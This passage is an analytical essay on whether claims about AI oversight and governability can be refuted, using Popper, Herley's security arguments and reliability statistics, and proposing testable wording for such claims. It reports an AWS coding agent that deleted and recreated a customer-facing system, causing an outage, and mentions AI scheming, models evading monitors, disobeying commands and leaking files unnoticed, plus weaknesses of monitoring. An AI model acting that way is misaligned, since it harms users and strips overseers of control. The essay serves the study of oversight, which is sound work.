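# Can an oversight regime be shown to fail? The falsifiability of claims about AI governance

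## What an oversight regime is and what it means to refute a claim about one

Developers, companies and governments often say that their AI systems are governable, meaning that people can detect a system's failures and correct or stop it in time to prevent some stated harm. Such a claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Many of these claims are worded so loosely that it is hard to name such an observation.

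For example, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers Kiro, an AI coding agent that can change live computer systems on an engineer's behalf. AWS states that by default Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action". In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro make changes to a service that customers use to track their cloud spending. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times, Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, and a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

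The December outage does not contradict the claim about Kiro if the claim is only that its default setting is to ask. But if customers take the claim as a promise that a person will stop a destructive change before it happens, the outage shows that the promise was false.

### Overseeing a system and controlling it

An oversight regime is all the people, rules, tools and powers meant to detect and correct a system's failures. Some of its parts are technical controls, which are devices or programs that detect, limit or stop a system, such as an automatic shutdown or the access permissions that Amazon blamed. Others are organisational controls, which are duties, procedures or checks that people carry out, such as an inspection or a review before release. AWS would normally require a second person's approval for changes like those in December, but The Decoder reports that the engineers did not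 need it. AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a working definition of human oversight, the human part of a regime, as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when their judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective when it makes harms less likely and less severe. Because the activity is deliberate, somebody has to hold the role, with training and a place in the organisation, so a bystander who happens to notice an error is not performing oversight.

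Overseeing a system is also different from controlling it, although laws and company documents use the words interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's operation and prevent failures. Oversight, in their usage, either happens afterwards or belongs to management and policy, and it works by detecting failures, repairing them or giving people reasons to avoid them. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers control it entirely through limits they set in advance. A bank that spots a fraudulent payment the next day and reverses it has overseen the payment without controlling it. (Gaube and colleagues draw the line elsewhere and count real-time intervention as oversight.)

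The distinction changes what would refute a claim. A failure undermines a claim of control as soon as it happens, but a claim of after-the-fact oversight can survive the failure if someone notices it and can undo the damage. Both control and after-the-fact oversight depend on detection, which Manheim and Homewood treat as indispensable to oversight of any kind.

### A procedure that exists and a procedure that works

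The sentence "a person oversees this system" can mean that an oversight procedure exists, that people followed it, or that it works, in the sense that fewer or smaller harms occur than would occur without it. A policy document is enough to show that the procedure exists. Signed checklists and system logs are strong evidence that people followed it. None of these records shows that the procedure works, since a useless procedure produces the same documents and signatures as a good one.

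Elaine Herzberg died in 2018 when a self-driving car hit her while its human operator sat inside. An oversight procedure existed, but the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for the operator to stop supervising it. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car alerted the operator to take over 0.2 seconds before the collision. Even an obedient operator could not have responded in that time.

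In that case, both compliance and effectiveness failed. An experiment described by EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission group, is more instructive because a person always made the final decision. Human resources and banking professionals received advice from an AI system that was programmed for fairness in some cases and not in others. If human review filtered out unfair advice, the professionals should have rejected advice more often when the system lacked that programming, but they followed both versions equally often. An auditor who checked only whether a human had reviewed each decision would have passed them all.

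Some observations count against a claim of oversight before any harm occurs. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement (2026)*, a legal analysis of AI in government agencies, suggests random audits for officials who approve AI recommendations faster than anyone could check them, and monitoring for officials who never override the system or who override it seemingly at random. Impossible speed is a stronger sign than never overriding, because an official who never overrides may be supervising a system that has made no mistakes. An auditor needs an independent count of the system's errors to distinguish that case from rubber-stamping. An official who passes both checks has shown some sign of reading the files, but may still miss the errors that matter.

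### What a claim has to forbid

The idea that a serious claim must be open to refutation comes from Karl Popper. He was a young man in Vienna in 1919, when astronomers tested Einstein's theory of gravitation during an eclipse. The theory implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly shifted, and photographs showing no shift would have refuted it. Popper (1957), in *Science*, contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, for whom he had done some work. When Popper described a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as further support for the theory.

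Popper concluded that confirmations are easy to find for almost any theory, and that they count only when the theory has made a risky prediction, one that could have failed. He thought a good theory rules out certain events, and that the more it rules out, the better it is. A theory that no conceivable event could refute is, in his view, not scientific.

A company's statement about oversight is not a scientific theory, but we can still ask what it rules out. "Our models are subject to appropriate human oversight" rules out nothing, because the company can interpret "appropriate" to fit whatever happened. It can say the oversight worked if no incident occurs, and also if one occurs and the company responds. By contrast, a bank might claim that a reviewer sees every payment above a stated sum before it leaves and blocks at least nine in ten of the fraudulent ones. That claim could turn out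 to be false within days, for example if one such payment left without review.

Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, apply Popper to computer security. They point out that vaguer claims are easier to corroborate and harder to refute, so making people state what evidence would falsify a claim forces them to say what they mean. Reviewers found this problem in a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case concerned scheming, the covert pursuit of goals by an AI system against its developers' wishes, and assumed that AI systems inside the company would face oversight at least as strong as that applied to human employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case (2026)* records the objection that this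 "default oversight" appeared only in the abstract and that its effectiveness was "asserted, not demonstrated". Unless the standard is written down, a reader cannot check whether it has been violated. Manheim made the complaint more bluntly in a post about his paper with Homewood, saying that developers should stop using oversight as a "magic word".

Popper thought irrefutable ideas could still have value, and he granted that Freud and Adler had probably seen some things correctly. Similarly, a company whose statement about its oversight is irrefutable may still have excellent oversight, but the statement gives an outsider no reason to think so.

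### Where the blame can go

The eclipse story makes refutation look easier than it is. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued early in the twentieth century that no one can test a hypothesis alone. To get a prediction out of it, a scientist has to add auxiliary assumptions about instruments, background conditions and so on, and when the prediction fails, any of these may be the culprit. W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge, and it now bears both names. Gillies sets it out as a schema, which for a claim C and auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ comes to this:

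If C and A₁ and … and Aₙ, then O.
But not O.
Therefore at least one of C, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

The logic does not tell anyone which.

When a prediction fails, it is sometimes right to blame an assumption rather than the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the classic pair of cases. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept Newton's mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, and the search led to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also deviated from prediction, astronomers postulated another planet, Vulcan, and again knew where to look for it. Vulcan did not exist, and the anomaly went unexplained until Einstein.

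Claims about oversight depend on many such assumptions. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve as flawed, including that the system will hand over to a human in unusual situations, that the operators have the authority to decide, and that they know what to do. Technical controls also depend on assumptions. A kill switch, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes, works only if someone has foreseen and specified the events that should trigger it, and a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to. After an accident, a defender of the regime can say that the oversight was sound and blame circumstances in which one of these assumptions did not hold.

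Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage has this form. Let C be the claim that human authorisation prevents destructive changes, and let one auxiliary assumption be that the engineer's permissions are set correctly. The destructive change happened, and Amazon gave up the assumption about permissions. This rescue is reasonable because investigators can check a permissions record, much as astronomers could check theirs with a telescope, but it protects only a narrow claim. If the claim is that AWS as a whole keeps its AI tools from causing outages, then setting permissions correctly is part of what AWS was claiming to do, so the error counts as a failure of the regime.

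This is the main reason to state claims at the level of the regime. Duhem's problem is that an experiment condemns a whole group of assumptions without singling one out, which is much less of a problem when the claim under test is about the whole group. People can still argue over whether the event was serious enough to count (Amazon calls it "extremely limited") or whether it fell within the claim at all, but those making the claim can settle these questions in advance.

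### Tests that are too easy to pass

A falsifiable claim may have passed only worthless tests. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) sets two conditions for data to support a hypothesis. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and if the hypothesis were false, it would very probably not have passed so well. A test that meets the second condition is severe. Mayo (2004) states the same rule in terms of errors, saying that a clean result indicates that an error is absent only if the test would very probably have detected the error had it been present.

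Suppose a company claims that its human reviewer catches at least 90% of an AI system's harmful outputs, and that one output in a thousand is harmful. An auditor draws 50 outputs at random and finds none that the reviewer wrongly let through. This result is consistent with the claim but barely tests it, because the chance that a sample of 50 contains no harmful outputs is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. A reviewer who approved every output would pass the audit that often. Suppose instead that the auditor gives the reviewer 50 outputs already known to be harmful, and the reviewer catches all of them. A reviewer whose true rate was exactly 90% would do this with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and a worse reviewer would do it even less often. The claim has therefore survived a serious test, at least for harmful outputs of the kind the auditor used.

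Mayo criticises a rival statistical approach, the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Its defenders hold that once the data are in, it makes no difference how severe the test was. This disagreement hardly matters for the sleepy reviewer, because a clean audit is weak evidence by the Bayes factor too. It is only about 1.05 times as probable with a perfect reviewer as with a sleeping one. The disagreement matters more when the hypotheses being compared are badly chosen. In an example that Mayo takes from her opponents, a single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black and so, by the Bayes factor, strongly favours the rival hypothesis that 90% are white, even though one swan hardly tests the 90% figure. Companies can make the same mistake when they describe an incident that their overseers caught. The incident refutes the idea that the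 overseers never catch anything, which few people believed, but leaves the rate at which they catch things almost untested.

### One control or the whole regime

Designers often build a regime in layers so that it can absorb the failure of any one part. Gaube and colleagues describe a layer of real-time overseers who correct single outputs, a systemic layer in which developers and others watch the system's behaviour over weeks and retrain it if it drifts, and a compliance layer that enforces laws and contracts. When a radiologist overlooks a mistake in an AI-written report, one control has failed once. Whether the regime has failed depends on the harm named in the claim. If the claim was that no patient would ever receive a wrong report, the regime has failed. If the claim was that the hospital would notice and correct any lasting rise in missed haemorrhages within a month, the single error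 does not refute it, but a lasting rise that went unnoticed for more than a month would.

A claim about a single control is undermined if the control failed, under the conditions it was built for, more often than the claim allows. A claim about a regime is undermined if the stated harm occurred, or if nobody detected and corrected a failure within the stated time. One such event refutes a claim that the controls always suffice, but not a claim that some control is necessary. Lack of power also counts against a regime. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity (2026)*, which derives criteria for AI governance from political theory, calls for both technical safeguards and institutional authority to compel changes or a shutdown. It also requires arrangements to degrade gracefully under stress. A regime in which the loss of one layer lets every failure through does not meet that standard,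 even if that layer has never been lost.

Adding layers of oversight helps less if the layers fail together. If three checks each miss one failure in ten and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same failure one time in a thousand. If their misses all have the same cause, that rises to one in ten. The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case worried about this for AI systems in particular, because many copies of a model share the same weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and so may share the same fault. They added that if AI systems help to write the monitoring and logging software later used to oversee AI systems, the oversight is no longer independent of what it oversees. Testing each layer on its own would not reveal either problem.

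A regime can also be weak overall even when one part performs well. For cases where no better measure exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough one: multiply the coverage, detection and remediation rates. A regime that watches 80% of a system's activity, detects 90% of the failures there and repairs 90% of those it detects has dealt with about 65% of all failures, though its detection team could truthfully report 90%.

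In the Kiro case, a technical control failed and the organisational control that might have caught the failure was not in place. Any claim that AWS's regime would prevent such an interruption was false in December 2025. Amazon makes a different claim about the longer run, that its internal review process, Correction of Error, lets it learn from every incident, and it cites mandatory peer review as one result. Another outage would refute that claim too if an AI tool with excessive permissions altered a production system and no second person had looked at the change.

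## Which claims of governability can be refuted, and how to word them

In February 2020 the US military adopted five principles for its use of AI, the last of which is that AI must be "governable". In *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the Department of Defense promises to build AI that fulfils its intended functions and can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to provide "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The principles remain the basis of the department's approach, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

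This is more testable than "appropriate human oversight", because it identifies a possible failure, in which a system misbehaves and nobody can switch it off. But it does not specify how fast the switch must work, who operates it or which behaviour counts as unintended. An earlier draft, in the 2019 *AI Principles* of the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers, was a little more definite. It referred to "human or automated" disengagement and to "unintended harm or disruption", where the final text has only "unintended consequences".

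Even the draft's wording was deliberately loose. In a footnote, the board asked whether the department should build AI systems that it can disable completely. It noted that the department may already use non-AI systems that nobody can turn off or recall after a certain point, and that a stricter standard for AI could constrain it. It also considered it reasonable to worry about AI systems that learn to disobey commands, and it said it had chosen the wording for these reasons. So if an AI-guided weapon ignored an order to abort shortly before impact, an official could reply that "governable" never meant the weapon could be recalled that late.

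### Why evidence can refute some claims and not others

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley, who studies computer security at Microsoft, worked out which security claims evidence can contradict. His argument starts from the fact that a break-in shows a system is insecure, but no amount of watching shows that it is secure, because a break-in could still happen later.

Herley puts this in terms of sets. Let Y be the set of all passwords that no thief will ever guess. We know a password is outside Y once a thief guesses it, but even if years pass without a correct guess, we do not know it is inside Y, since a thief may guess it next week. Herley calls such a set untestable.

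Now let X be the set of passwords with some recommended property, such as being random and more than 40 characters long. There are two claims one might make about X:

Sufficiency: X ⊂ Y (every password with the property is safe).
Necessity: Y ⊂ X (every safe password has the property).

We could refute the claim that a property is sufficient for a password to be safe by finding a password that has the property and that a thief guessed anyway. We cannot refute the claim that the property is necessary, because we would need a safe password without it, and nobody can show that a password is safe. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not strictly refute the usual advice to choose long and complicated passwords, because it does not show that his password was safe.

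A time limit makes such a claim refutable. "Someone will guess that password" is consistent with any number of years in which nobody does, but Herley's fifteen years would have refuted "someone will guess it within ten years". Attaching a probability also helps. If such a password had a 20% chance of being guessed each year, independently of other years, the chance of it lasting fifteen years would be 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%.

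One way to avoid the problem is to define security as meeting a list of design goals. Anyone can check whether a system meets the goals, so the claim that it does is testable. But the list is only useful if meeting the goals helps prevent break-ins, and claims about that have the same asymmetry. A break-in at a system that meets every goal shows that the goals were not enough, but neither attacks nor their absence can show that a goal was unnecessary.

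Mathematical proof does not remove the problem either. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, describes the case of seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers wrote 8,700 lines of code and about 200,000 lines of proof that, among other things, the code keeps information confidential. Four years later, the Spectre attack showed that secrets could be inferred from small differences in how long a processor takes to do something. The proof had not covered timing, so its theorem still held for the properties and the model that the developers had written down, but the claim that those properties were enough to keep secrets on a real computer was false.

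All proofs of this kind rest on assumptions about attackers, and Herley points out that experience corrects only some of them. A successful attack shows that we were wrong to assume attackers could not do something, but nothing shows that we were wrong to assume they could, so we keep a defence we don't need. For example, a developer who assumes that an AI model cannot get round its monitor will learn of the mistake if the model does so and someone notices. A developer who assumes that the model could talk any human reviewer into anything will build controls to match, and will never learn from smooth operation whether they were needed.

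### Governable systems and systems that will escape

"This system is governable" is a sufficiency claim about the whole oversight regime, so one failure that leads to the stated harm refutes it.

"This system will escape governance" is different because it has no date, so it could be confirmed but never refuted. Even fifty years in which the system obeys every instruction would be consistent with it. The same is true of the necessity claim "without an independent shutdown switch, this system is unsafe". If a developer runs the system without the switch for ten years and nothing happens, that shows only that nothing has happened yet.

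This is a little unfair to developers, since making a clear claim exposes them to a risk of refutation that critics avoid by leaving their claims undated. A critic may still be right, for excellent reasons that don't depend on the system's track record, and the event that would settle the argument may be one that nobody should wait for. But a critic who wants years without incident to count as evidence has to say how many. For example, the claim "Within two years, this agent will take an action that its operators have forbidden" would be refuted if two years passed without such an action.

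Herley's argument is also difficult to apply to AI because he assumes that we recognise a bad outcome when it occurs. This is reasonable for a bank account, where the money is gone, but less reasonable for oversight, where one of the failures we worry about is a failure to notice things. If an AI agent passes confidential files to an outsider and its overseers miss it, their records will show no incident. An event can refute the claim that a system is governable only if somebody is in a position to see the event, and that person should not depend on the same monitoring that failed.

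### The ratchet

Evidence can show that controls are too weak but never that one of them is unnecessary. Herley compares this to a ratchet, because a new attack, or even speculation about one, can justify adding a countermeasure, while "no possible observation argues one out".

The peer review that AWS made mandatory after the Kiro outage shows how this works. If no further outage occurs, the review will get the credit. If one does occur, AWS will have a reason to add another check. Neither result gives anyone at AWS a reason to drop the review, even if it is in fact useless. (It may well be useful. The trouble is that AWS would get the same feedback either way.)

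Herley's main evidence that this matters comes from passwords. Users have heard for years that passwords should be long, contain special characters, differ for every account, change regularly and never be written down. He could find no organisation that backed this advice with evidence of better outcomes or with a testable claim. In an interview, IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), he said mistakes were to be expected, but that experts took decades to discover theirs because they had cut themselves off from feedback.

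The accumulated rules can also become impossible to follow. Using a different password for each account is sufficient to stop a breach at one company from spreading to another. But someone with 100 accounts who treats this as necessary, and uses passwords of moderate strength, has to remember 4,525 random bits, which Herley compares to memorising the first 1,362 places of π. In set terms, each rule Xᵢ can be sufficient against its own threat even when no system can satisfy all the rules at once. The same could happen in AI oversight if an organisation treats two rules as necessary for the same system: that a person must approve every action, to guard against rash decisions by the AI, and that the system must shut out an intruder within one second, to guard against fast attackers. The organisation could not follow both, because a person cannot review and approve the shutout in that time.

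The ratchet also gives no basis for ranking controls by importance. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts differed widely on the importance of common pieces of advice. If nobody has measured what the controls achieve, their ranking depends on whose assumptions sound more plausible.

However, the ratchet only describes what evidence can do, and people in authority can remove controls without evidence. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, did something like this in its January AI strategy. It ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive any non-statutory requirement, and it listed test and evaluation among the areas where "blockers" must go. The strategy does not specify what evidence the board needs before it waives a requirement. Its general reason for haste is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks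 of imperfect alignment". This comparison does not specify a harm, a period or a way of measuring either risk, so it is as hard to refute as the claim that every waived requirement was necessary.

### Claims that a control makes things better

Few security experts would say that security fails completely without a particular control. They are more likely to say that the control helps, as in "security is improved if passwords are changed regularly". Herley thinks this milder claim cannot be refuted either.

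Suppose researchers find the same amount of fraud among people who change their passwords regularly and people who do not. A defender of regular password changes can say that they are a second line of defence, like lifeboats, which make no difference unless the ship sinks. Or the defender can say that thieves are currently using an easier method and will turn to old passwords later. The study may also have been too small. Herley gives the example of an attack that hits one user in a million each year. If researchers watched a million unprotected users for a year, there would be about a 37% chance that they saw no attacks, in which case even a perfect defence would look useless.

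All these replies can be correct, but if they are always available, no result counts against the measure, and "security is improved" cannot be refuted. Redefining "secure" does not help. If we define a password's security as the number of guesses it withstands, longer passwords are more secure by definition, but we have learned nothing about fraud. A company could do the same with oversight by calling a system "more governable" whenever it adds a control.

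I would not conclude from this that graded claims are irrefutable as such, and neither does Herley, who offers a repair.

The person making the claim states the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. If those conditions hold and the outcomes are the same with or without the measure, the claim is false. To test whether lifeboats help, we would compare only ships that sank. If passengers on ships with lifeboats survived no more often than passengers on ships without them, and there were enough sinkings to tell, lifeboats would not have helped.

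Researchers can also create the conditions. In the EU Policy Lab experiment on human review, professionals received advice from an AI system without fairness programming, so nobody could attribute the poor result to a lack of problems to catch.

Comparative trials can also justify removing a safeguard. Suppose AWS dropped the second review for a random half of its low-risk changes and found after a year that both halves had caused equally many faults. If the trial was large enough to detect a difference that AWS cared about, AWS would have good evidence that the review was not worth keeping for those changes. It could not responsibly run the same trial with changes that might take down a hospital's systems, and a year without a catastrophe in either group would be very little evidence anyway. Herley's critics can therefore use trials to make claims testable when the harms are frequent and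 tolerable. For rare disasters, they have to settle for staged failures and time-limited predictions about smaller events.

### A paper that lists how it could be wrong

Some authors now apply this discipline to their own claims about AI oversight. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) asks when the records of an AI agent's actions can settle a factual question that matters in law. For example, one agent at a bank might read confidential files about a merger while another sends messages to the trading desk, both with permission. A log would show the reading and the sending, but not whether information from the files ended up in the messages, which is what a regulator would want to know.

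Janssen claims that a record can be used to answer such a question only if it classifies events in the relevant legal terms (for example, "confidential source") and contains the relation on which the answer depends, such as where a piece of information came from. He breaks his argument into 33 claims, grades the evidence for each, and states for nine of them what would refute the claim. One such refutation would be a question of this type that can be answered from a bare log alone.

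Janssen also plans an experiment in which three panels of experts will judge the same cases from different records. The first will get a bare log, the second will also get a record of where information came from, and the third will get both of these plus the legal classification. If the first panel does as well on questions about relations as the third, Janssen will count his criterion as false or trivial. He has not yet recruited anyone, so there are no results.

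His claim can be refuted even though it is a necessity claim. Herley's argument applies only where nobody can observe success, as with a password, which we can never observe will stay safe. Here, we can observe that an expert got the right answer from a bare log, as long as someone else knows the truth.

The register still has gaps. Janssen allows a record to contain the required features "in functionally equivalent form", so if a bare log did answer a question, a defender could say it must have contained the equivalent. To prevent this, he would have to say in advance which logs count as bare. His test also depends on the panels' results being "not distinguishable", and with small panels, almost any two results would be indistinguishable. He says he will set the panel size by a power analysis before recruiting, which would deal with this problem.

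### What a refutable claim has to state

A refutable claim of governability specifies the system and its version, the harm, the conditions of use, the period, the tolerated failure rate, the observer, and the consequences of failure.

The version matters because evidence about one model may not carry over to the next. The Department of War wants to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release, so a model whose trial ends in March may no longer be in use by May.

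A claim of governability should name a harm that an outsider can recognise. "Unintended behaviour" does not qualify, since only the designers know what they intended. It is also better to name an event that comes before the serious damage, such as an ignored order to stop, so that the claim can be refuted before a disaster happens.

Herley warns against vague conditions such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", because people can always argue afterwards about whether the attacker was motivated enough. Writing the conditions down also settles in advance which excuses are legitimate. If a developer claims that operators can stop a drone even when an enemy jams its radio, the developer cannot later blame the jamming if they fail to stop it.

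Predictions of failure need a time period, for the reasons above. A time period also helps with claims of safety, because everyone then knows when to check the results.

A single failure refutes a promise that a control will never fail, but few developers can honestly make that promise. If they promise a low failure rate instead, no single failure refutes it, so they have to say beforehand how many failures in how many trials would. Regulators have set such rates for other stop controls. The FAA's *Section 417.309*, a US rule on rocket launches, required the systems that end the flight of a stray rocket to have a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence.

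The observer needs access, time and preferably no stake in the result. The Pentagon is short of such people. It reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to the GAO. That month, its office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The military services and agencies do much of the work themselves, so the people checking a system may belong to the organisation that wants to use it. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that officials concede AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

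Finally, failure should have a consequence, because otherwise a developer whose claim is refuted can carry on as before. The consequence should also be hard to waive, which is a concern in a department that has a board for waiving requirements.

Suppose the makers of a self-steering surveillance drone say, "The drone is governable, because we can disengage it if it shows unintended behaviour." The table rewrites this claim one element at a time.

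| Element | Vague claim | Refutable claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System and version | "The drone" | The drone with navigation software 4.2, its automatic return function and one trained operator. A new software version needs a new trial. |
| Harm | "Unintended behaviour" | The drone leaves its assigned area and stays outside for more than 30 seconds. |
| Conditions of use | None | Flights over land by day or night, in winds up to 40 km/h, with up to four drones per operator and up to ten minutes of radio jamming. |
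| Period | None | 1 January to 31 December 2027. |
| Tolerated failure rate | None | At most one boundary crossing in 100 lasts more than 30 seconds. |
| Who observes | "We" | The test range's safety office, which uses its own radar and does not report to the drone programme. |
| What follows from failure | None | The department grounds all drones with version 4.2 until a new version passes the same trial. |

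The drone may rarely leave its area by itself, in which case a year without incidents would provide little evidence about the failure rate. So the safety office would have to send it across the boundary on purpose, say 300 times during the year, without warning the operators. If the true failure rate were exactly one in 100, seven or more failures would occur only about 3% of the time, so the department could agree in advance that seven or more failures refute the claim. At that same rate, all 300 crossings would pass without a failure about 5% of the time, so a year with no failures would be good evidence that the true rate is lower. One to six failures would leave the question open, and the department should decide beforehand whether the drone may keep flying in that case.

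The new claim is much narrower than the old one. A drone that never leaves its area could still film the wrong house, and the trial would not detect this. The makers could write and test a separate claim about that harm, but they could not cite the boundary trial as evidence that the drone is governable in general.

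## Testing technical controls that should almost never fail

The makers of the surveillance drone needed about 300 staged boundary crossings to support a claim of at most one failure in 100. Engineers hold some technical controls to a much stricter standard. US aviation regulators, for example, expect each safety-critical system on an airliner to average at least a billion flight hours between failures. Nobody can test a system long enough to support that claim directly, so engineers and regulators rely on other kinds of evidence, which vary widely in quality.

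### How many clean trials a claim needs

Let p be the highest failure rate that a claim allows, per use or per hour. If the true rate were exactly p, the chance that n independent trials would all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, and a worse control would pass even less often. For a clean run to be a severe test in Mayo's sense, this chance has to be small. By convention it should be at most 5%, so we need

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

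The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p.

A claim of at most one failure in 10,000 uses therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A claim of at most one failure per billion hours needs three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of operation. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017), a study of how regulators judge airliners and nuclear reactors, gives the commonly quoted figure of 114,000 years, which is one billion hours. A system that averaged one failure per billion hours would have about a 37% chance of passing a test that long, so 340,000 years is the better figure.

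The rule of 3/p allows no failures. A tester who decides beforehand to tolerate one failure needs about 4.7/p trials, or 47,000 instead of 30,000 for the first claim. The tester also has to assume that the trials resemble real use, that the failure rate stays constant and that someone recognises every failure. For example, 30,000 successful trials of an emergency brake on dry roads provide little evidence of how it would perform on ice.

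### Refuting a bad claim is usually cheaper

Suppose a developer claims that an emergency stop fails once in 10,000 uses, when it actually fails once in 100. On average, a tester will see the first failure after 100 trials. That failure would already undermine the claim, because a stop that just met the claim would have only about a 1% chance of failing within its first 100 trials.

The tester could treat any failure in the first 500 trials as refuting the claim. A stop that just meets the claim would fail this test about 5% of the time, and the bad one would fail it more than 99% of the time. Supporting the claim takes 60 times as many trials.

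The advantage disappears when the claim is only slightly wrong. If the stop really fails twice in 10,000 uses, a tester who wants at most a 5% chance of error in either direction needs about 157,000 trials and should reject the claim if 23 or more fail.

Passing a control that does not meet its claim is a false acceptance, and failing one that does is a false rejection. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, show how expensive it is to keep both errors rare. They imagine a tester who has to distinguish a system that fails once in ten billion hours from one that fails once in a billion. With a 5% risk of false rejection and a 1% risk of false acceptance, the tester has to wait for three failures, which would take an average of 342 years even with 10,000 copies running if the system is as good as claimed. Stopping at the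 first failure would be quicker. But if the tester still wants to limit false rejections to 5%, the worse system will pass more than half the time. (Bank supervisors face the same trade-off when they check risk models against later losses.)

### Why testing cannot reach these rates for most software

Butler and Finelli worked at NASA and published their paper in 1993, when aircraft makers were giving computers more and more functions. Software fails when an input triggers a flaw that has been there from the start, whereas a valve can fail because it wears out. The failure rate of software therefore depends on how often such inputs occur in use. This is why testers cannot simply choose convenient inputs.

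Butler and Finelli looked at ways to avoid the impossible test. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug, but on fewer than 0.1% after they removed six. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was good enough to control an aircraft. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The extrapolation also assumes that the trend continues far beyond the range in which anyone has checked it.

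Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. But people who solve the same problem tend to make mistakes in the same places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than there would be if the versions failed independently.

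Better programmers might write versions that do fail independently, but no practical experiment could establish that they had. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, testers who ran them for 100 years would have a better than 90% chance of seeing no shared failure. They might then conclude that the versions are independent and estimate a failure rate for the system hundreds of times lower than the true one. As Butler and Finelli put it, "negative results are possible, but never positive results".

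Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached much the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by examining how much confidence different kinds of evidence could provide together. If a company has a good record with similar products and its new product also passes a long test, we should be more confident than if we had only one of these facts, but Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the gain is modest. Even if engineers built a system that almost never failed, they would not know it until the system had been in use for a very long time.

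Littlewood and Strigini were scathing about how the aviation industry dealt with this. Its software standard acknowledged that no available method could measure such low failure rates with enough confidence, and called for good development practice instead. They took this to mean that "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". They preferred systems that did not need near-perfect software. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, for example, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000. A plant that needed greater reliability had to have a separate safety mechanism.

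These arguments do not set one limit for all software. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month, each test takes a tenth of a second, and the system fails at their target rate, testers could expect to see a failure after only 16 days. They set such cases aside because an aircraft's controls receive ten or more inputs a second. But many oversight controls are of this kind, such as an emergency stop for an AI agent that operators use a few times a year. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one important case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard.

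Computers have also made testing much cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that engineers can now simulate enormous numbers of trials, so doubts about the test itself matter more. The simulator may not reproduce the real conditions, and the program that marks the results may not recognise a wrong answer. Suppose we think a control is as likely to be bad as good, and that there is a 1% chance that the marking program passes everything. After a million clean trials, we should still think there is about a 1% chance that the control is bad, and another million would not lower it.

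According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software with the most demanding safety functions, but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Meanwhile, reliability requirements have become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in ten million, and that the limit in the proposed design for a later British reactor was one in a billion.

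### Shutdown valves and hidden failures

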